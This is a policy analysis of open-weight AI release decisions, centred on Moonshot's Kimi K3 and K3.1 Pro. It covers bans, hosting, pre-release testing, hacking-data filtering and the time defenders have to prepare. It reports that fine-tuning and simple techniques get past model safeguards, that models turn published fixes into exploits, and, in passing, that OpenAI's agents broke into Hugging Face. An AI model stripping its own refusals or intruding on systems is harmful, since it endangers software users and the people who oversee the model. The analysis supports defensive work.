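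The draft's derivative clause covers any model "substantially derived" from a banned one, so it could affect products sold under American brands. Fortune reported that Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 coding agent, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Composer 2 might well qualify as a derivative, but Inkling's status is less clear.

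A ban of this kind reduces the number of American companies willing to build on Kimi, since many of them also sell to the government, but it doesn't prohibit Moonshot from doing anything. The government signed the order about 18 months after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 and published it three months later. Such a ban could not delay a release, and it would not deter criminals who want to misuse K3, because they don't sell software to the Pentagon.

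### Hugging Face and other download sites

Moonshot depends on other companies, many of them American, to get its model to users. Hugging Face could refuse to host the weights, or agree to hold an upload while officials finished a test. In July it was unlikely to do either voluntarily, because it had just signed the letter against restrictions. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Officials would now be asking Nvidia, which campaigns for open weights but also needs the Commerce Department's permission for some of its most valuable exports.

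A refusal would change where people download the model. Moonshot could post the files on its own servers or on ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs. It could also use BitTorrent, which lets people who have the files pass pieces of them to one another. Mistral released its Mixtral model this way in December 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link on X.

Storage and bandwidth are cheap compared with training. If 1,000 people downloaded K3's 1.56 terabytes directly from Moonshot, the company would have to send 1.56 million gigabytes. At five cents a gigabyte, a fairly ordinary price from a cloud company, that would cost $78,000.

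Users would lose some convenience. Many programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically, and people trust the official page to hold the genuine files. Moonshot could address the trust problem by publishing checksums, short codes that anyone can compute from a file to confirm that nobody has changed it. If only Hugging Face refused, a determined user might be delayed by a day. Casual users would be more likely to give up, but few of them can run K3 anyway.

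Hugging Face could do more about altered versions. People who strip the refusals from a model usually want others to find the result, and Hugging Face is where others would look. Removing those copies would make them harder to find, but this would happen in the months after a release.

### Cloud companies and chip makers

Since few people can run K3 themselves, cloud companies have more influence over its use than Hugging Face does. If every cloud company refused to host it, only organisations with their own large clusters could use the published weights.

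But American hosts can't achieve this by themselves. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that by the day after the weight release, Alibaba's cloud unit had announced that K3 could run on its system of in-house Zhenwu chips, and another platform had adapted the model to Huawei's Ascend 910C. Neither company needs Nvidia's chips or the US government's approval to run K3. Moonshot would also keep selling access itself.

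If American hosts refused to offer the model, this would therefore mainly hurt American businesses that want a cheap model but won't send their data to China. Criminals would have fewer hosts to choose from, but they wouldn't mind using a Chinese one. Some misuse might become harder for American investigators to trace, because they can serve warrants on American hosts but usually not on Chinese ones.

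Cloud companies have a better chance of hindering people who want to retrain the model. Twenty H100s can just about hold K3, but fully retraining a model by standard methods takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For K3 that is 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far fewer chips.

A cloud company will notice a new customer who asks for 560 chips and can ask what they are for, but it is much less likely to notice one who asks for 20. It also can't easily tell from outside whether a customer is removing a model's refusals or training it to read invoices. For a smaller model, someone could do this work on their own hardware, without a cloud company.

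Chip makers and the programmers who maintain serving software have less influence. Nvidia's engineers could decline to tune their software for K3, and the maintainers of vLLM could decline to include Moonshot's code. The model would then run more slowly or cost more to run on American chips. But vLLM is open-source, so Moonshot could publish its own modified copy the same day, and Chinese chip makers would welcome the chance to offer the better-prepared hardware, which they usually don't have.

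These companies are easiest to influence before the release, while they are deciding whether to prepare for it. A host that already has K3 working and customers waiting will be reluctant to drop it over a vague warning. In July the government would also have been asking for help from companies that had just publicly opposed restrictions. Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and AMD had signed the letter by the day after the weights came out. Amazon had not signed it, but it was selling Z.ai's models by October.

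## What the developer can do before it publishes

The developer can decide not to publish the model, while hosting companies and download sites can only make a published model harder to get. Until the upload, the developer controls who has the weights, so it can run tests that outsiders can't. It also sets the release date and can change it, as Moonshot could have done for Kimi K3 in July with a single post on X.

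### What an announcement leaves open

Postponing the release is the easiest step. The model stays as it is, the developer can still publish it later, and anyone already paying for hosted access can keep using it.

The developer can also offer more limited access than it announced. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 statement of the American company's release policy, describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the company's servers, where it can monitor use and revoke access. Giving the weights only to approved people is riskier. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights.

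The developer can also publish an altered model. In May 2024 Meta described Chameleon, a model that could read and produce both text and images. When Meta published the weights in June, it left out image generation for safety reasons. Most of the ability was evidently still in the weights, because within weeks researchers in Shanghai restored it by training a small part of the model on about 6,000 images. The training took half an hour on eight chips.

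A developer can also cancel the release. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it, then postponed the release and seems never to have published the weights. Press reports attributed this to disappointing performance, not safety concerns.

Removing dangerous knowledge is much harder once training is over. A developer can add refusal training in days, but users can often undo it with a few steps of fine-tuning, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains. (The social enterprise Concordia AI wrote this guide with Z.ai.) "Unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget something, have done little better. Researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Other researchers have tried to confine an ability to a separate module that the developer could leave out at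 release, but so far only in small models.

Tse and colleagues think the most durable protection is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. The developer has to decide to do this months before it announces the model. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after the announcement, it could go back to a copy saved before the relevant training stage and repeat that stage with different data. For a flagship model, this would probably take longer than the 11 or 12 days Moonshot left between announcement and release.

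### GPT-2 and gpt-oss

OpenAI popularised staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It announced the model in February but, citing concerns about fake news, impersonation and spam, published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed in November. Between stages, OpenAI worked with four research groups that studied misuse, detection and bias.

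In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in one study found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the August version. OpenAI also warned that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. It said its detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text, was not accurate enough to use alone.

This doesn't show that staging prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may not have been dangerous. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats the episode as an early scare about open weights that passed. The delay also became much less effective in August, when two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full model. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing.

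In March 2025, OpenAI promised gpt-oss, its next open-weight language model. On 10 June, Altman postponed it until later in the summer, giving a reason unrelated to safety. He said his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time.

A month later, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed the release again. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* dates this to 12 July and reports that OpenAI delayed the model indefinitely to run more safety tests. Altman added that the company wanted to review "high-risk areas" and that it could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published the model on 5 August, 24 days later.

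OpenAI seems to have used the delay for testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reports that OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study compared gpt-oss with Moonshot's Kimi K2. Moonshot published K2 only on 11 July, so OpenAI must have run at least that comparison during the delay.

*Beyond the Binary*, written that July while gpt-oss was still on hold, suggested that the delay could set an important precedent. It also pointed out that OpenAI was applying its own standards without outside oversight. Another company could have published a similar model with hardly any testing.

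### What a developer can test

Thinking Machines tested its Inkling models in three ways before publishing them. It ran its own tests of the models' dangerous knowledge and their responses to harmful requests. It also gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which tested whether the models would help with hacking or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and reran the tests for dangerous abilities.

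The fine-tuned versions did no better at these tasks than other open-weight models, so Thinking Machines decided that publishing was unlikely to add material risk. This test was weaker than OpenAI's because it measured only what the models could already do once they stopped refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to get better at dangerous tasks. Still, it is a good minimum for any open-weight release, since someone who wants to misuse a model is likely to try removing its refusals first.

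Forgetting a test can cause problems even if no serious harm follows. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 without the toxicity testing that the company required. They took the model down within about a day because of the omission, but other people had already posted copies.

### Removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed the material about hacking that it found in two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The material was in the text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final refinement, and in the environments where the model practised tasks during reinforcement learning. Moonshot kept the general coding work in both stages. This precaution was available only during training.

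Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To measure the effect of its filtering, the company compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without it. The comparison used xdev-bench-hard, an internal test in which a model finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks, and the unfiltered version solved 90.5%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

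The table also gives results on two other exploit tests, which ITHome republished from Moonshot. K3's ExploitBench score comes from UK AISI / CAISI, whose set-up may have differed.

| Model | xdev-bench-hard (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 32.2 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | – | – |
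| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100 | 42.4 |

At face value, filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks it failed. But K3.1 Pro still beat K3 by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 for the unfiltered version, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest must have come from something Moonshot kept. The filter may have missed some hacking material, but general coding practice is probably the main reason. Writing exploits requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does in memory and debugging until something works, and a model learns all of this from ordinary programming.

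Even the 9.5 points are less certain than they look. Moonshot has not published the test, but every xdev-bench-hard score in the table is a multiple of 1/21, to the decimal place given:

$$\tfrac{7}{21}=33.3\%,\quad \tfrac{12}{21}=57.1\%,\quad \tfrac{17}{21}=81.0\%,\quad \tfrac{18}{21}=85.7\%,\quad \tfrac{19}{21}=90.5\%$$

This strongly suggests that the test has 21 tasks. If so, the filtered model solved 17 and the unfiltered one 19, and two equally capable models could easily differ by two tasks through luck. The improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to be luck. Moonshot may have used 42 or 63 tasks, or averaged several runs, which would make the measured effect of filtering somewhat more trustworthy.

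Whether Moonshot met its aim depends on what it meant by the frontier. The three closed models in the table all beat K3.1 Pro on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it did not extend the frontier of all AI models. The frontier of downloadable models matters more here, because people who can't get unrestricted access to a closed model can still download an open one. On Moonshot's own test, filtering moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's model, the best open-weight competitor in the table, to just below it. If the test has 21 tasks, each gap is a single task. But Artificial Analysis, testing independently, ranked the published K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models for hacking.

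Moonshot also reported no result on fine-tuning. This is the most important omission, because anyone with the weights can try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. They would be starting from K3.1 Pro, which already solves most of the tasks.

### What experiments on filtered data have found

The best evidence that the effects of filtering training data can survive fine-tuning comes from research on biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, then used a small classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computation.

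The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training, and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

The experiment has important limits. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Tse and colleagues point out this weakness, which matters more for a model that can search the web. They add that researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities, so developers can't be sure what to remove.

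Anthropic researchers got a more modest result the same year when they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, the filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by about a third, with little effect on its other abilities.

Filtering will probably work less well for hacking than for biology. Thinking Machines notes that much of biology rests on specific findings, such as which reagents and conditions a protocol needs. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily work them out itself. Hacking depends more on general skill with code. The company also accepts that a capable model might work out what a developer has filtered out, and it treats the whole approach as an open research question.

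O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data from the start of training. Moonshot filtered the data only in later stages, and built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had finished pretraining and could already exploit some flaws. So the durability O'Brien and colleagues found in small biology models may not carry over to K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot could have checked this between the announcement and the release. Running 300 million tokens of hacking text through K3.1 Pro once, with 104 billion active parameters, would take roughly

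$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. A cluster of 750 H100s, running at 40% of its peak speed, could do that in about ten minutes. Preparing the text and testing the result would take much longer, and reinforcement learning would take longer still. But 12 days should have been enough for at least a basic version of the attack.

### Proposals for deciding whether to publish

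After these tests, the developer still has to decide which results should stop a release. Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A green model can be released with open weights, provided the risk is broadly acceptable even after other people alter it. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, such as vetted access, or hosting through an API while the developer evaluates whether to publish the weights. If a model is red, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

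The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how much harm society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves as published. They also set a lower threshold for an open-weight model than for a closed model of the same ability, because the developer can't monitor or restrict its use after publishing it.

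They give no formula for combining the four and recommend a "holistic judgment". This accurately reflects the state of the evidence, but a developer in a hurry could convince itself that the answer is green.

In his taxonomy, Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker they have in mind before they run any tests, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone programmer with a weekend and a criminal group with six months and rented chips might get very different results from the same weights, so a test is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify which attacker it represents. Zhang compares this description to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial so that they can't choose their question after seeing the results. He doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so developers can use his taxonomy to improve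 their tests but not to decide whether to release a model.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that a model's openness depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Most models could still be released openly. Above a set safety threshold, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as medical researchers apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in sandboxes, controlled environments that don't give them the files. The paper accepts that some models might never become safe enough for any open tier. The plan's weak point is the verified download, because one careless or dishonest researcher can make the weights public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

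Of the three, Tse and colleagues' zones are the easiest to apply to K3.1 Pro, and they suggest it belongs in yellow. A green rating requires that altered versions pose acceptable risk, and Moonshot reported no tests of altered versions. Moonshot's own unfiltered model shows roughly what a well-resourced team might achieve by putting the hacking data back, so the relevant score is at least 90.5%, not 81.0%. People who only want to get past the refusals may not need to train anything, because Struppek and colleagues found a simple workaround.

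Moonshot also could not rely on the July assessment of K3. Tse and colleagues say developers should test again after any material change to the training data, post-training methods or architecture. Moonshot put far more computing power into post-training and, according to ITHome, replaced some of K3's attention layers.

The best argument for green is that DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same exploit test, so publishing K3.1 Pro added little. But that lead may amount to a single task, and Artificial Analysis's ranking contradicts it. Red seems too strict, since no public evidence shows that K3.1 Pro crossed a line that would justify suspending its release.

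Moonshot nominally followed the yellow-zone recommendation by hosting K3.1 Pro through its API for 12 days before publishing the weights, but it had set the date on the first day, so the release did not depend on any test result. According to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, Z.ai had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first in August, then broadened access and opened the API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Moonshot could also have made its release conditional by announcing which tests K3.1 Pro had to pass, though customers and hosting companies would then have had no firm date to plan around.

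## Using the time to prepare defences

Even if a developer publishes its weights on the announced date, others can limit the harm without the developer's consent. Software makers can fix flaws before attackers have the model, governments can warn hospitals and water companies, and firms that make DNA to order can check their customers more carefully.

Most defensive preparation takes longer than the 11 or 12 days that Moonshot left. But defenders can start before an open-weight model is announced, because by then a closed-weight model has usually had similar abilities for several months.

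### What defenders can do in 11 or 12 days

Finding flaws is the quickest part of preparing defences. When Anthropic tested its Opus 4.6 model on Mozilla's Firefox browser, finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as turning one into an attack. Several hundred attempts to produce an exploit cost about $4,000 in total. Only two succeeded, and only because the testers had removed some of the browser's defences. This favoured defenders, who can fix a flaw without exploiting it.

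Exploits have since become much cheaper to build. Anthropic had a small Z.ai model, GLM-5.3-Flash, combine a known Chrome flaw with another known flaw into a working attack. The work cost $20.40 and took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

After finding a flaw, the software maker has to write a fix, test it and ship it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) points out that Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. A browser maker could therefore ship one or two updates between Moonshot's announcement and its release of the weights.

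Installing the fix is slower, because thousands of separate organisations have to do it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, among flaws attackers were already known to be using, organisations had fixed only about 15% after 30 days and took about 55 days to fix half. Attackers typically started scanning for such a flaw within five days of its publication. These figures are a few years old, and browsers that update themselves get fixes much faster. But the figures cover the flaws that organisations had most reason to fix quickly, so ordinary flaws probably take longer to fix.

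Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament and colleagues gave Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model built a working attack for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in the form of a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The researchers had spent more than $100,000 on the project by then, much of it on building a realistic test environment. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

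Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly. This protects them less when a model can work out the flaw from the changed code. Keeping the source code secret doesn't fully prevent this. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 21 patches for the core of Windows, without source code, and the model turned eight of them into attacks that took full control of the machine.

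Rushing out fixes between announcement and release can therefore reveal flaws to attackers. Suppose a company publishes a fix five days after Moonshot announces a model. When the weights come out a week later, most customers won't have installed the fix, and anyone with the model can use it to study the fix for clues to the flaw. Leaving the flaw unpatched is still worse if the model could find it without the fix. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and publishing fixes separately for flaws that an attacker could combine.

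Governments can issue warnings much faster than organisations can patch. In December 2021 a severe flaw became public in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of programs use. About a week later the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian agencies to deal with it within six days. A warning about an AI model would be vaguer because it would not identify a particular flaw. A hospital network could not replace a ten-year-old scanner before the release, but it could still install overdue updates, take unneeded machines off the internet and check that its backups work.

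Security teams can also prepare to detect and respond to attacks. A team could use the developer's API to run the newly announced model against a copy of its own network, then write alerts that detect the model's activity. This would take a skilled team a few days, though many organisations don't have one. Teams should decide in advance which AI model to use in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the leading US models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

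There are fewer quick defences against biological misuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customers are. They could start reviewing more orders by hand within days, but changing the screening software takes far longer. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software missed them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix and published the results in October 2025. The updated software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

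Official rules on DNA screening change even more slowly. The White House published a framework for federally funded buyers in April 2024. In May 2025, President Trump ordered his officials to revise it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

| Response | Who acts | Usual time | Feasible in 11 or 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws with AI | Software makers, researchers | Hours to days | A first search of exposed code |
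| Shipping a fix | Software makers | A week or more | One or two browser updates |
| Installing fixes | Every organisation using the software | About 55 days for half of urgent flaws | Less than 15%, at the usual pace |
| Warning operators | Cybersecurity agencies | Hours to a week | A warning and simple precautions |
| Preparing detection and response | Security teams | Days to weeks | New alerts, a test of backups |
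| Tightening DNA screening | Synthesis companies, governments | Days for manual checks, months or years for software and rules | More manual checks |

### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models usually match a closed-weight model that is several months old, so the closed model's results give some idea of what is coming. Epoch AI estimates this lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day *t* from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest day *s* on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. In symbols, the lag on day *t* is

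$$L(t) = t - \max\{\,s \le t : \Pr(E_{\text{open}}(t) > E_{\text{best}}(s)) \ge 0.05\,\}$$

where *E* is a model's score on the index. Epoch estimated the probabilities by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results and recalculating the scores. The lag averaged four months, against three in an earlier analysis that ran from January 2023 to October 2025.

The 5% threshold favours open-weight models, since one can count as having caught up while probably still being worse. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old, had scored 153.5, but that was within K2.6's margin of error. If Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

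Epoch also gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. And closed developers don't always release their strongest models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

For hacking, AISI used a simpler method. It gave open and closed models the same tests, found pairs with similar scores and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

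AISI based its estimate on only two open-weight models and treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI's limited effort with the open models would also make the lag look longer than it is. The closed models it matched them with all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result could not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

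| Estimate | Abilities | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter reading |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

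The last estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Someone planning defences should probably assume four months, since preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. Four months is still about ten times as long as either of Moonshot's gaps.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. On 4 June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, warned that open-source models could soon reach similar hacking ability and might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Counting from April, open-source models would reach that level between September and November.

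Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it promised the weights in two weeks and published them three days early, on 25 August. Anthropic then tested the model on ExploitBench, as UK AISI and CAISI had done with Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On this test, an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview after four to five months, a little sooner than Strait's range implied. Anyone who started preparing in April had more than 100 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and another 11 before the weights came out, while anyone who waited for the announcement had only those 11 days.

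GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview in every kind of hacking. Epoch's broader index of hacking ability puts it level with the best closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview existed. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments, which may have helped it most on benchmarks like ExploitBench. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also ran the comparison itself. CAISI published its own tests on 17 September, so it had not stopped publishing altogether in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

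An open-weight model that matches an older closed one may also be cheaper to use. AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 per attempt with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. So an attacker could make many more attempts than the first users of the closed model could on the same budget.

### The adaptation period

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should use this delay to make society less vulnerable to dangerous AI abilities, instead of trying to stop those abilities from spreading. She calls the delay the adaptation buffer, meaning the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She thinks limiting who has a dangerous ability gets harder every year and would require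 increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of building a model with that ability keeps falling.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm an AI ability causes at a given level of spread. It describes three ways to adapt: making harmful use less likely, blocking it before it does damage, and limiting the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might mean tracing and prosecuting extortion gangs, patching the hospital's servers, and keeping backups that let it reopen within a day.

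The plan's main weakness is that defenders may waste the time. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but 59 days later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, including hospital trusts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar worry from Papadatos, who argues that developers shouldn't open-source dangerous abilities. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. A few more months would help a hospital with a budget and a plan, but not one with neither.

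The lag could also shrink with little warning. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out only 59 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it did more post-training, and that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. If the developer didn't expect this, outsiders who relied on an average lag could be surprised too. The estimates so far don't show a clear trend. The lag in general ability has grown slightly, and estimates of the lag in hacking ability have moved in both directions.

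Advance notice also depends on closed developers telling people what their models can do. If a company kept a strong model secret for six months, an open-weight developer might match it before defenders knew what such models could do.

Nobody could build a defence against some harms in four months. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, but the first were authorised almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, DNA screening and better air filtration would reduce the risk but could not remove it. AISI also says its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities, so biosecurity planners can't assume they have four to seven months. For these harms, preventing the release is much more valuable than extra time to prepare.

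### Early access to closed models in 2026

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This figure does not measure how many of the vulnerabilities the software's makers have fixed, or how many users have installed the fixes.

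Firefox gives a better idea of the results because Mozilla has published its fixes. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) records that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had identified in its initial evaluation with Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, one of them 20 years old, compared with about 30 a month over the previous 14 months.

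Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." It argued that until then the best a browser maker could hope for was to make attacks too expensive for most people. The autumn's experiments make that optimism look premature. Mozilla had one of the earliest and best-reported head starts of any software maker, yet GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox versions in a row about six months later. The attacks on the most recent versions used a newly published fix together with a separate flaw that nobody had made public, so at least one serious flaw remained after Mozilla's big clean-up in April.

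Still, Mozilla's fixes left attackers with hundreds fewer flaws to choose from. The early access probably made attacks on Firefox harder, but not impossible.

### Whether an open-weight developer can do the same

Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before the release. On the day of the announcement, it also offered to scan the code of open-source projects with a GLM model and opened a public list of security flaws its models had found. Axios put the total at more than 2,400, including over 1,000 that Z.ai classed as critical or high severity. Some of the flaws were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

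The list already had 2,400 entries on the first day, so Z.ai had done much of this work before announcing the model. The 11 days that followed were long enough for partners to run the model on their most important code, but not for most of the world to install the resulting fixes. Publishing three days early shortened the period further.

Z.ai also did little to slow attackers down afterwards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. To match Glasswing, an open-weight developer would have to give defenders the model months before publishing the weights.

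Moonshot's hosted access to K3 and K3.1 Pro gave defenders less of an advantage, because attackers could use the models on the same day. A software maker could still search its own code for the flaws that K3 would find, then search again with a stronger closed model. This might have been useful to a small company without access to Glasswing. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot makes a similar case for open weights, saying they help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

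Practical obstacles would have kept many defenders from using K3 before its weights were released. Moonshot was short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers soon after the launch. Many banks and government contractors would also refuse to send unpublished code to a server in China. They can run the model privately once the weights are out, but by then attackers can too.

Defenders fixed a Firefox flaw before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, although the model that had used it in attacks was GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues had told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla released the fix in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Firefox users then had eight days to install it before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. On 30 October, Ament and colleagues warned that K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

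## The case for and against acting in the gap

Mozilla needed nobody's permission to fix Firefox before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Delaying the weights themselves is a bigger step, because it takes something away from everyone who was waiting to download them. The argument for doing it needs five premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Outsiders can judge how dangerous the model is before the release.
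3. Somebody can stop or delay the release.
4. A delay gives people real protection.
5. The delay costs less than the harm it avoids.

The argument fails if any of these five premises is false. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

### When irreversibility is a reason to wait

Hardly anyone disputes that a release is permanent. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft's July 2026 letter against "premature restrictions", concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released. Anthropic, which refused to sign the letter, agrees. According to The Decoder, AISI has warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

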